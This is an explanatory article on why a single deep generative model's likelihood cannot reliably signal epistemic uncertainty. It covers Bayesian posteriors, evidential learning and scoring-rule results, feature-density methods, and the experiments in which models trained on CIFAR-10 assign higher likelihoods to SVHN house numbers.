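# Why a single model's likelihood cannot reliably express epistemic uncertainty in deep generative models

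## What is a generative model's likelihood, and what is epistemic uncertainty?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and can then produce new examples that resemble them. Many of these models can also compute an input's likelihood, which measures how probable the input is under the learned distribution. Engineers have long hoped to use the likelihood to detect inputs unlike the training data, because familiar inputs should score higher than strange ones. In doing so, they are trying to detect epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

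### Probabilities, densities and bits

The likelihood of an input x, written p(x | θ), is the probability or probability density that a model with fixed parameters θ assigns to x. The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, often many millions of them.

For discrete data, such as words, p(x | θ) is a probability and never exceeds 1. For continuous data it is a density, which cannot be negative and must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs. Its value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, for instance, has density 10 everywhere in that interval. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that one must integrate the density over a region to get a probability.

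Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many models treat it as continuous. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that a density model can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods on such data by putting ever narrower and taller spikes on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log density of the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability that a corresponding discrete model gives to the original images, which makes discrete and continuous models comparable.

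Since the likelihood of a whole image is astronomically small, researchers work with its logarithm, and for images they usually report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x | θ) / D

Here D is the count of numbers in the input. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so D is 3,072. Because of the minus sign, fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. As Theis and colleagues note, the average negative log-likelihood of a discrete model equals the number of bits that an ideal lossless code built on that model would need. Without compression, each colour value takes 8 bits and the whole image takes 24,576. *DiffEnc* (2023) reports 2.64 bits per dimension for one model on a standard set of such images, or about 8,100 bits per image. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to huge differences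 in likelihood. For images of this size, a difference of one bit per dimension changes the likelihood by a factor of 2 to the power 3,072, a number with 925 digits.

### How training arrives at a single model

Training looks for parameters that bring the model's distribution close to the true distribution of the data, p_data, which nobody can observe directly. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

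KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) = E[log p_data(x)] − E[log p(x | θ)]

E stands for the average over inputs drawn from the true distribution. The first term does not depend on the parameters θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second average, the mean log-likelihood of real data. In practice, the training examples stand in for the true distribution. This is maximum likelihood training, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it is convenient because it never requires the value of p_data at any input.

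The divergence becomes infinite if the model assigns zero density to a region where data occur, but the penalty for spreading density over empty regions is mild. Theis and colleagues show the effect by fitting one round Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) to data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum likelihood fit avoids giving any data point a tiny probability, and as a result it places a lot of probability where there are no data.

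Maximum likelihood training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the model's parameters. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, observe that modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, so several settings may explain the same data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, picture the likelihood of the training data as a landscape over parameter settings. A sharp peak means the data largely determine the parameters, while a flat top means many other settings would fit nearly as well. The point estimate gives only the location of the maximum, so it omits this information about the shape around it.

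### Four ways to compute a likelihood

A network can easily output a positive number for any input. Turning that number into a density requires dividing it by the total of the network's outputs over all possible inputs, which is infeasible to compute for images. The main families of generative model handle this problem in different ways.

Autoregressive models cut the input into an ordered sequence and predict each piece from the pieces before it:

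p(x | θ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is a distribution over a short list of values, such as the 256 levels of one colour channel in a pixel, so the network can normalise it easily. The product of the factors is an exact likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) applied this factorisation to images pixel by pixel, and most language models apply it to text.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that every input arises from a hidden code z, usually much shorter than the input. One draws z from a simple distribution p(z), and a network called the decoder turns it into a distribution over inputs. The likelihood of x is then an average over all codes that might have produced it, which is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z | x) of promising codes, and training maximises a lower bound:

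log p(x | θ) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z, θ)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x from its code, and the second keeps the distribution of codes close to p(z). The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes for x and the correct one. After training, sampling many codes from the encoder and reweighting them can give a closer estimate, as in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019).

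Normalizing flows use an invertible function f that maps each input to a point z of the same size, where z follows a simple density p_z such as a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

log p(x | θ) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches a tiny volume around x. If f doubles all lengths along a line, an interval in x maps to one twice as long in z that holds the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x). Computing the likelihood exactly requires every layer to be invertible and to have a determinant that can be computed efficiently. Many of the experiments on unfamiliar images use Glow, a flow published in 2018.

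Diffusion models start from a fixed procedure that adds noise to an input in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse those steps. Lai and colleagues treat the result as a variational autoencoder with a chain of codes, in which the noising procedure is the encoder and needs no training. The likelihood is therefore also given as a lower bound. This bound can be good. The model in *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) beat the previous best score of 2.80 bits per dimension on its small-image benchmark, at a time when most work on diffusion focused on how the images looked. Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, produce samples but define no explicit density, so they provide no likelihood.

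### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves and remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman introduce the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of study would settle the toss. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that someone who knew the exact probabilities of all outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible.

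The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how we set up the problem. Two classes of object may overlap if we measure only their width but separate cleanly once we also measure their weight, and what looked like irreducible randomness disappears. The terminology is also unsettled. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have variously defined epistemic uncertainty using densities, information and variances, which are not the same. For generative models, the most natural meaning is the one in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), uncertainty about the model's parameters due to limited training data.

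The true density, which a generative model tries to learn, describes the randomness of the data. A low value at x means that inputs like x are rare. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how precisely the training data determine that value.

A small calculation shows how likelihood and epistemic uncertainty can differ. Suppose ten adults have an average height of 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and that heights follow a bell curve. A curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm fits the ten measurements about as well as one with 10 cm; their likelihoods differ by less than a factor of two. The densities of the two curves differ by a factor of 1.4 at 170 cm, but by a factor of about 2,900 at 210 cm. The density is therefore fairly well determined near the average and very uncertain at 210 cm. With 100,000 measurements, the density at 210 cm would be known to within about ten per cent. It would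 still be tiny, because people of that height are rare, but there would be little epistemic uncertainty about how rare they are.

The calculation assumes that a bell curve is the right family of curves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count uncertainty about the choice of family as epistemic. They argue that this uncertainty nearly vanishes for a neural network, which can take on almost any shape, but that uncertainty about which shape is right tends to be large, especially where data are sparse.

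Bayesian statistics keeps the competing candidates instead of choosing among them. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which says how plausible each parameter setting is before any data arrive, and combines it with the likelihood of the training data 𝒟:

p(θ | 𝒟) ∝ p(θ) · p(𝒟 | θ)

The posterior is the probability distribution over parameter settings after taking the training data into account. It is broad with ten heights and narrow with 100,000. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, often with a handful of samples. Each sample is a complete generative model with its own likelihood for every input. Several models used together, whether sampled from a posterior or trained separately, form an ensemble. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato distinguish rarity from ignorance by noting that if all the members of an ensemble were perfect density estimators, they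 would agree that an unfamiliar input is unlikely.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

The practical interest in all this goes back to a problem with neural networks in industry. A network may pass every test and then, in routine use, receive data unlike anything in its training set. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied how the reliability of a network's outputs falls off with the novelty of its inputs, and tried out a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The proposal that later authors take from Bishop is simple. Fit a density model to the training inputs, choose a threshold τ, and refuse to trust the network on any input x for which

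p(x | θ) < τ

As Nalisnick and colleagues restate the reasoning, the network was probably trained on too few examples from a low-density region to make reliable decisions there. Low density thus serves as a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty. Bishop's rule needs a good density estimate, which was hard to get for data as complex as photographs before deep generative models. It also needs a threshold τ, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard choosing one as an inherent difficulty of the approach.

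Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input came from the same source as a large set of training inputs. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector's score ranks a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. For example, if the score is bits per dimension, where higher means more unusual, two in-distribution images might get 3.1 and 3.5 and two out-of-distribution images 3.3 and 4.0. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

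Most of the early experiments draw on four public sets of small images:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels.
- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.

Because the images in each pair of datasets are the same size, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can also score SVHN images, and one trained on FashionMNIST can score MNIST digits. Under Bishop's rule, each model should assign lower likelihoods to images from the dataset it wasn't trained on, but in 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that those images got higher likelihoods in both pairs.

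## Why can one fitted density not say how much the model knows?

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that nobody should have relied on Bishop's rule with a model trained to a single setting of its parameters. They object to what such a model leaves out, and the core of their objection would hold even if every trained model had happened to rank the images correctly.

### What the training data leave open

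Maximum likelihood training scores a parameter setting only by the density it gives the training examples. Because a density has to integrate to 1, raising it at those examples lowers it elsewhere, but the score does not depend on where. Two settings that give every training example the same density therefore get the same score, however much they differ over the rest of the input space.

Suppose a model has to learn how often four symbols occur, and the training data are 50 As and 50 Bs. One parameter setting gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each, C 0.019 and D 0.001. Another swaps the values for C and D. Both give the training data the same likelihood, but the first makes C 19 times as likely as the second does. The maximum likelihood solution gives A and B 0.5 each, which implies that C can never occur, yet its likelihood on the 100 examples is only about 7.5 times that of the other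 two settings. Whichever setting we keep gives a single probability for C and doesn't show what the others would have given.

For a deep generative model, nearly all of the input space is like C and D. The data do not determine the density there, so it depends on the architecture, the random initialisation and the optimiser.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato reach this conclusion by analogy with classifiers. A classifier trained to a point estimate is often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and the usual explanation is that the point estimate represents only one of many plausible parameter settings. Generative models use the same kind of network and the same training principle, so they argue that the density model deserves the same distrust on unfamiliar inputs. They call it a common misconception that generative models are immune to this problem because they model the inputs themselves.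 A simple method in a few dimensions, such as kernel density estimation, might be immune. It places a small bump on each training example, so its density falls off away from the data by construction, whereas a deep network's density is not guaranteed to do so.

Glazunov and Zarras draw the stronger conclusion that without Bayesian inference over the parameters, one cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the model therefore cannot give robust likelihoods for out-of-distribution inputs. Almost by definition, a single parameter setting does not reveal the spread of the alternatives, although Bayesian inference is not the only way to find them (retraining on fresh data would also work). But the argument alone does not establish that this hidden spread is what makes the likelihoods of unfamiliar images go wrong.

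### Five measurements or five hundred

A one-parameter model makes the missing information easy to calculate. Suppose that measurements follow a bell curve whose variance is known to be 1, and that only its mean μ is unknown. With a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally plausible, n measurements that average 0 give a posterior that is itself a bell curve, centred on 0 with variance 1/n. The point estimate is μ = 0 whatever n is, so the fitted density at x = 4 is always

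p(4 | μ = 0) = e⁻⁸ / √(2π) ≈ 0.000134

To see what the point estimate hides, let μ vary over the posterior. The log-likelihood is

log p(x | μ) = −½ log 2π − (x − μ)²/2

Expanding the square leaves two terms that change with μ, namely xμ and −μ²/2. Their variances are x²/n and 1/(2n²), and they are uncorrelated, so

Var[log p(x | μ)] = x²/n + 1/(2n²)

| At x = 4 | n = 5 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted density | 0.000134 | 0.000134 |
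| Variance of the log-likelihood | 3.22 | 0.032 |
| Density across the central 95% of the posterior | 0.0000027 to 0.0030 | 0.000094 to 0.00019 |

A density of 0.000134 describes a rare event that we understand well if the model was fitted to 500 measurements. With only five, it is a guess, and the true density could easily be twenty times higher or lower.

For a fixed n, the variance grows with x² while the density falls, so the least probable inputs are also those whose density is least certain. A density threshold, as in Bishop's rule, would therefore pick out exactly the right inputs in this model. But this is because the model's only adjustable parameter shifts a curve of fixed shape along the line.

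The pattern does not hold when data are packed more tightly in some regions than in others. Suppose 996 of 1,000 measurements spread evenly over an interval 100 units wide, and the other four fall in a separate interval 0.01 units wide. If we take the two intervals as given, the estimated density is about 0.01 in the wide interval, with a sampling error of about 0.2%, and about 0.4 in the narrow one, with a sampling error of about 50%. The estimated density is forty times higher in the narrow interval, even though we know the density there far less precisely.

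### What an average hides

A Bayesian approach keeps all the plausible parameter settings, but averaging their predictions again produces a single number that cannot express epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose chance of heads, α, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both coins, because averaging over α removes the epistemic uncertainty. They credit the statistician Ronald Fisher with the point that knowing two chances to be equal differs from not knowing the chances at all.

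The probability of two heads in a row is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin it is the average of α², which is 1/3. The first head is evidence that the unknown coin favours heads, so the probability of a second rises to 2/3. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is 11/12 for the unknown coin and still 1/2 for the fair one. The probability of heads on a single first toss is 1/2 for both coins, so it does not show whether more data would change it.

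The bell curve behaves the same way. Averaging its density over the posterior gives another bell curve, with variance 1 + 1/n. At x = 4 the averaged density is 0.00046 after five measurements and 0.000136 after 500. Someone who knew for certain that the variance was 1.2 would also get 0.00046, so we cannot tell from this number whether it reflects wide scatter or too little data. Having fewer measurements also raises the density at x = 4, because the average is dominated by the few values of μ that give x = 4 a higher density. If we used a threshold on the averaged density to detect unfamiliar inputs, x = 4 would seem more familiar after five measurements than after 500.

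Joint predictions and second-order distributions both preserve the difference. A joint prediction gives the probability of several outcomes from the same source together, like the two heads. A second-order distribution assigns probabilities to whole probability distributions. It is flat over all values of α for the unknown coin and a spike at 1/2 for the fair coin. A density model with fixed parameters is first-order because it gives one distribution over inputs. A posterior over its parameters is second-order because each setting of the parameters is a complete distribution over inputs, which is why Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato look at how much the settings disagree about an input.

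A second-order distribution also lets us divide the uncertainty into parts. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe the usual division, which relies on entropy, H, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(average distribution) = average of H(each distribution) + remainder

The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Both coins have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the unknown coin, 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic, because many of the possible coins are biased and therefore partly predictable. Ahdritz and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model estimates from an X-ray that a bone has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or it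 may be clear to an expert while the model cannot distinguish between a diagnosis that certainly requires a cast and one that certainly does not. In the second case, the whole bit is epistemic.

### Why an ordinary loss does not supply the missing information

Evidential deep learning methods try to train a single network to output a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over distributions. The network returns the parameters of this distribution in one pass, using a fraction of the compute an ensemble needs. These methods train the network as usual, by minimising a loss on observed outcomes.

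This kind of training works well for first-order predictions. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the logarithmic loss, −log p(outcome), is lowest on average when the predicted probability of heads is 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether the same approach can work for second-order predictions, which are distributions over probabilities. They set two minimal requirements: the reported uncertainty should shrink on average as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the second-order distribution should concentrate on the true probabilities.

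The simplest second-order loss is the first-order loss averaged over the distributions to which the network assigns probability. For a coin with probability α of heads, under the logarithmic loss, a flat distribution over α has an average loss of 1 on any toss, whereas a spike at α = 1/2 has a loss of only 0.69. Spreading the distribution out increases the loss even when little is known about α. Bengs and colleagues prove that for any convex loss, which includes the common ones, the minimum always lies at a spike, however small the sample. In the coin example, the spike is at the observed frequency of heads, whether the coin has been tossed three times or three million.

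Developers of evidential methods therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that the spike returns if λ is too small, and that the distribution can't converge to the truth if λ is too large. They concede that their bounds may leave a range of λ between the two where neither result applies.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, give a sharper account that covers a wide class of these methods. They show that training pulls the network towards a fixed target distribution, and that the target does not depend on the size of the sample. For a coin with a fraction f of heads, the target under the logarithmic loss is a Beta distribution, the standard family for an unknown probability, with parameters

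1 + f/λ and 1 + (1 − f)/λ

The parameters do not depend on the number of tosses. If half the tosses are heads and λ is 0.1, both parameters are 6, which gives the Bayesian posterior after five heads and five tails. The network would aim for this distribution whether it had seen ten tosses or a million, because these methods apply the penalty to every training example, so the total penalty grows as fast as the evidence. Letting λ shrink as 1/n would restore the Bayesian answer in the coin example. Bengs and colleagues consider such a schedule but object that the uncertainty would then be controlled from outside.

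These results concern particular losses, and a cleverer loss might conceivably escape them. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for one in both classification and regression, and proved that none is proper under fairly general conditions. The two coins show the obstacle. Suppose a forecaster's real belief is the second-order distribution Q, and the forecaster reports Q̂. The expected loss is

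S(Q̂, Q) = Σ p̄(y) · L(Q̂, y), summed over the outcomes y

where p̄ is the average of all the distributions in Q. The belief Q enters only through that average. Since p̄ is 1/2 for both coins, each possible report has the same expected loss whichever coin the forecaster has in mind. No loss can then make the spike the uniquely best report for the fair coin and the flat distribution the uniquely best report for the unknown one. The theorem needs its conditions because a loss that ignores the report altogether never penalises honesty, and so counts as proper in a trivial sense. As Bengs and colleagues acknowledge, the conditions do not cover every conceivable loss.

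This argument does not require labels. Modeling repeated coin tosses is a density estimation problem with two possible inputs, and the formula for S also holds when y is an entire image. We could give a generative model an extra output for its own uncertainty, but the loss on single training images would not train it to make that output accurate.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the training data, which are single outcomes, and the sample of probability distributions needed to judge a second-order prediction properly. No such sample can exist, since a coin, for example, has only one bias. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty appears to be necessarily Bayesian, and that the result will partly reflect the prior. Even a flat prior affects the result, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a cube. If we consider all side lengths from 1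 to 3 cm equally plausible, the volume has an even chance of being below 8 cubic centimetres, although 8 is only about a quarter of the way through the range of possible volumes, from 1 to 27.

Epistemic uncertainty may not have to be defined in Bayesian terms. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution that needs no prior. It is the distribution of predictions at x from ordinary models, each fitted to a new training set of the same size drawn from the same source. Its spread is the uncertainty due to limited data. They compared evidential networks with this reference on a synthetic two-class problem, using between 100 and 1,000 training examples and 100 redrawn training sets. Without a penalty, networks trained on the average loss gave distributions concentrated almost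 at a single point. With a penalty, the distributions were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty's weight, λ, as fixing an uncertainty budget for the training set as a whole. They don't regard their reference as the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of network and optimiser.

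Redrawing the training set means fitting many models, as Bayesian inference does in a different way. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that faithful uncertainty estimates seem to require accounting for uncertainty about the model. They train one network to imitate a set of models fitted to resampled data, which takes more computation but gives better results. The other option is to collect richer data. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two independent labels for the same X-ray can help separate ambiguity in the scan from the model's ignorance, because two doctors often disagree about an ambiguous scan but not about a clear one. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to use such pairs of labels to correct a classifier's reported uncertainty.

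### Density as a guide to a classifier's ignorance

Despite these flaws, evidential networks are good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, so the absolute amounts can be wrong. They hypothesize that the uncertainty scores act as estimates of density in the network's feature space, the internal representations from which it makes its predictions. If so, density is a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty.

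There is a reasonable case for using density to measure epistemic uncertainty. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, call epistemic uncertainty "inversely proportional to the density of training examples". Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain how density can help a classifier distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Its probabilities may be 50–50 because two classes overlap, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or because there are no examples of any class in that region, which is epistemic uncertainty. The density of the inputs is high in the first case and low in the second.

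*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a simple method. They train an ordinary image classifier, then fit one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images. For a new image, the total density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the classifier's probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three sets of unfamiliar images.

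| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one classifier | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Feature density, one classifier | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Entropy of the average, five classifiers | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Disagreement, five classifiers | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

Feature density beats the single classifier's entropy on all three and roughly matches an ensemble that takes five times as much compute to run. It can also distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. In one experiment, either feature density or entropy determined which handwritten digits people labelled next, from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by feature density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while selecting by a single classifier's entropy never gave much more than 50%. Ambiguous digits also have high entropy, and labelling them improves the classifier little.

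Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that a single model's entropy can rank two inputs in the wrong order of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has clearly more epistemic uncertainty about one input than about another, but about the same total uncertainty for both. Then at least one member must have lower entropy for the input with more epistemic uncertainty.

Feature density works here because it is used to assess the ignorance of a different model, the classifier. The classifier may not know which label belongs to an input, and the density shows whether the classifier had similar examples to learn from. This use assumes that the density estimate is correct. When we ask about the density model's own ignorance, we can't make that assumption, and the estimate alone can't show how far to trust it. In the bell-curve example, a classifier that used the fitted density as its warning signal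 would receive 0.000134 at x = 4 whether the estimate was based on five measurements or 500. Some evidential methods, as Shen and colleagues describe, multiply the density by the number of training examples to get an approximate count of the evidence near an input. This count reflects the sample size, but any error in the density estimate carries over to it.

Mukhoti and colleagues guard against bad density estimates by using a very simple density model. A Gaussian's density falls in every direction from its centre, so features far from all the classes get a low density even if the model has learned nothing about them. The risk then lies in the network that computes the features. If it maps an unfamiliar image to the same place as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse, the density will be high and the error will go undetected. To discourage this, they use residual connections,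 which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances.

The choice of network affected the results on a harder test, in which classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had to detect images from outside its classes. With ResNet-50, which has residual connections, feature density reached an AUROC of 59.4%, compared with 55.5% for disagreement among three such networks. With VGG-16, which lacks residual connections, feature density reached only 51.7%, barely better than guessing, while disagreement among three networks reached 56.6%.

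## What likelihoods do trained models give to unfamiliar data?

The argument from missing information implies that a fitted density may be wrong far from the training data, but not whether it will be too high or too low. Experiments since 2018 have found a regular pattern in which image models tend to give smooth, simple images high likelihoods and busy or noisy images low ones, even when the simple images come from a dataset not used in training.

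### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, each small enough to fit on a single GPU. They scored each model on held-out test images from its own dataset, images from another dataset, an image of a single shade, and random noise. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihoods.

| Glow trained on | Own test images | Unfamiliar dataset | Flat image | Random noise |
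|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per number between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 numbers in a colour image. A typical SVHN house number therefore gets a likelihood about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images do not explain the difference. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout.

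The flat grey image receives the highest likelihood, although it looks nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Noise takes nearly 16 bits per value, about twice as many as storing the image uncompressed. A likelihood threshold would therefore easily reject noise but accept house numbers and flat grey images.

The same thing happened with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

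Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in two other kinds of model, an autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, on both original pairs of datasets, but published only histograms for these. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports averages for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN: 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 2.15 on SVHN, and 2.92 on FashionMNIST against 1.64 on MNIST. These gaps are close to Glow's, although the two models compute likelihoods in different ways. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues reproduced the reversal with their own autoencoder and Glow, and noticed that both models also reconstructed the unfamiliar images well.

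The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. Someone who tested only these pairings would conclude that Bishop's rule works.

The SVHN-trained Glow needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN's test images, while the CIFAR-10-trained Glow needs 2.389. Because the second model was not trained on house numbers, it needs about a third of a bit more per dimension, or about 1,000 bits more per image. This excess can only be detected by comparison with a model that was trained on house numbers. The second model's likelihood alone doesn't reveal it, because house numbers take few bits to encode in the first place.

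### Smaller variance as an explanation

In the CIFAR-10-trained Glow, the log density of the code f(x) was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the log-determinant, or volume term, was high enough to give SVHN the higher overall likelihood. To test whether the volume term was the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues built a constant-volume Glow, whose layers shift their inputs without rescaling them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. This model still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

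This restricted flow is simple enough for a rough calculation. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one. Near any point x₀, we can approximate log p(x | θ) by its value at x₀, a slope term and a curvature term. We then average the approximation over each distribution and subtract. The values at x₀ cancel, and if both distributions have their mean at x₀, so do the slope terms. This leaves

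E_q[log p(x | θ)] − E_p*[log p(x | θ)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the density decreases in every direction from x₀, data closer to x₀ have a higher log density on average.

For the constant-volume flow, with Gaussian codes of variance s² and the measured variances of the two datasets, the predicted lead of SVHN over CIFAR-10 becomes

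(1 / 2s²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The α's depend on the network's parameters, but they enter only as squares, so the lead cannot be negative for any parameter values. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

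Two further observations fit this account. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared, and a model trained on it assigns higher likelihoods to the other datasets than to ImageNet. Moving every pixel value towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

If the formula holds, it counts against the idea that the reversal comes from uncertainty about the parameters. Every parameter setting would give SVHN the higher likelihood, so the ranking could not depend on which setting training produced. The size of the difference could still vary between settings.

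The derivation makes strong assumptions, however. The means of the two datasets are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. The approximation is reliable only near the average image x₀, but real photographs lie far from it. The calculation also sets the second derivatives of f to zero, as if the flow were linear, which would make a flow with Gaussian codes a single Gaussian. In fact, a neural network computes the shift in each layer. The formula also treats all pixels as uncorrelated. Even if these assumptions held, the result would cover only constant-volume flows, so it does not establish anything definite about ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or autoencoders.

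Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation directly. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels. (The paper gives this figure as the variance, but the change in pixel variance it reports fits only a standard deviation.) SVHN's pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet Glow gave the noisy SVHN images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found the same effect with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC for detecting noisy SVHN images approached 100% once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

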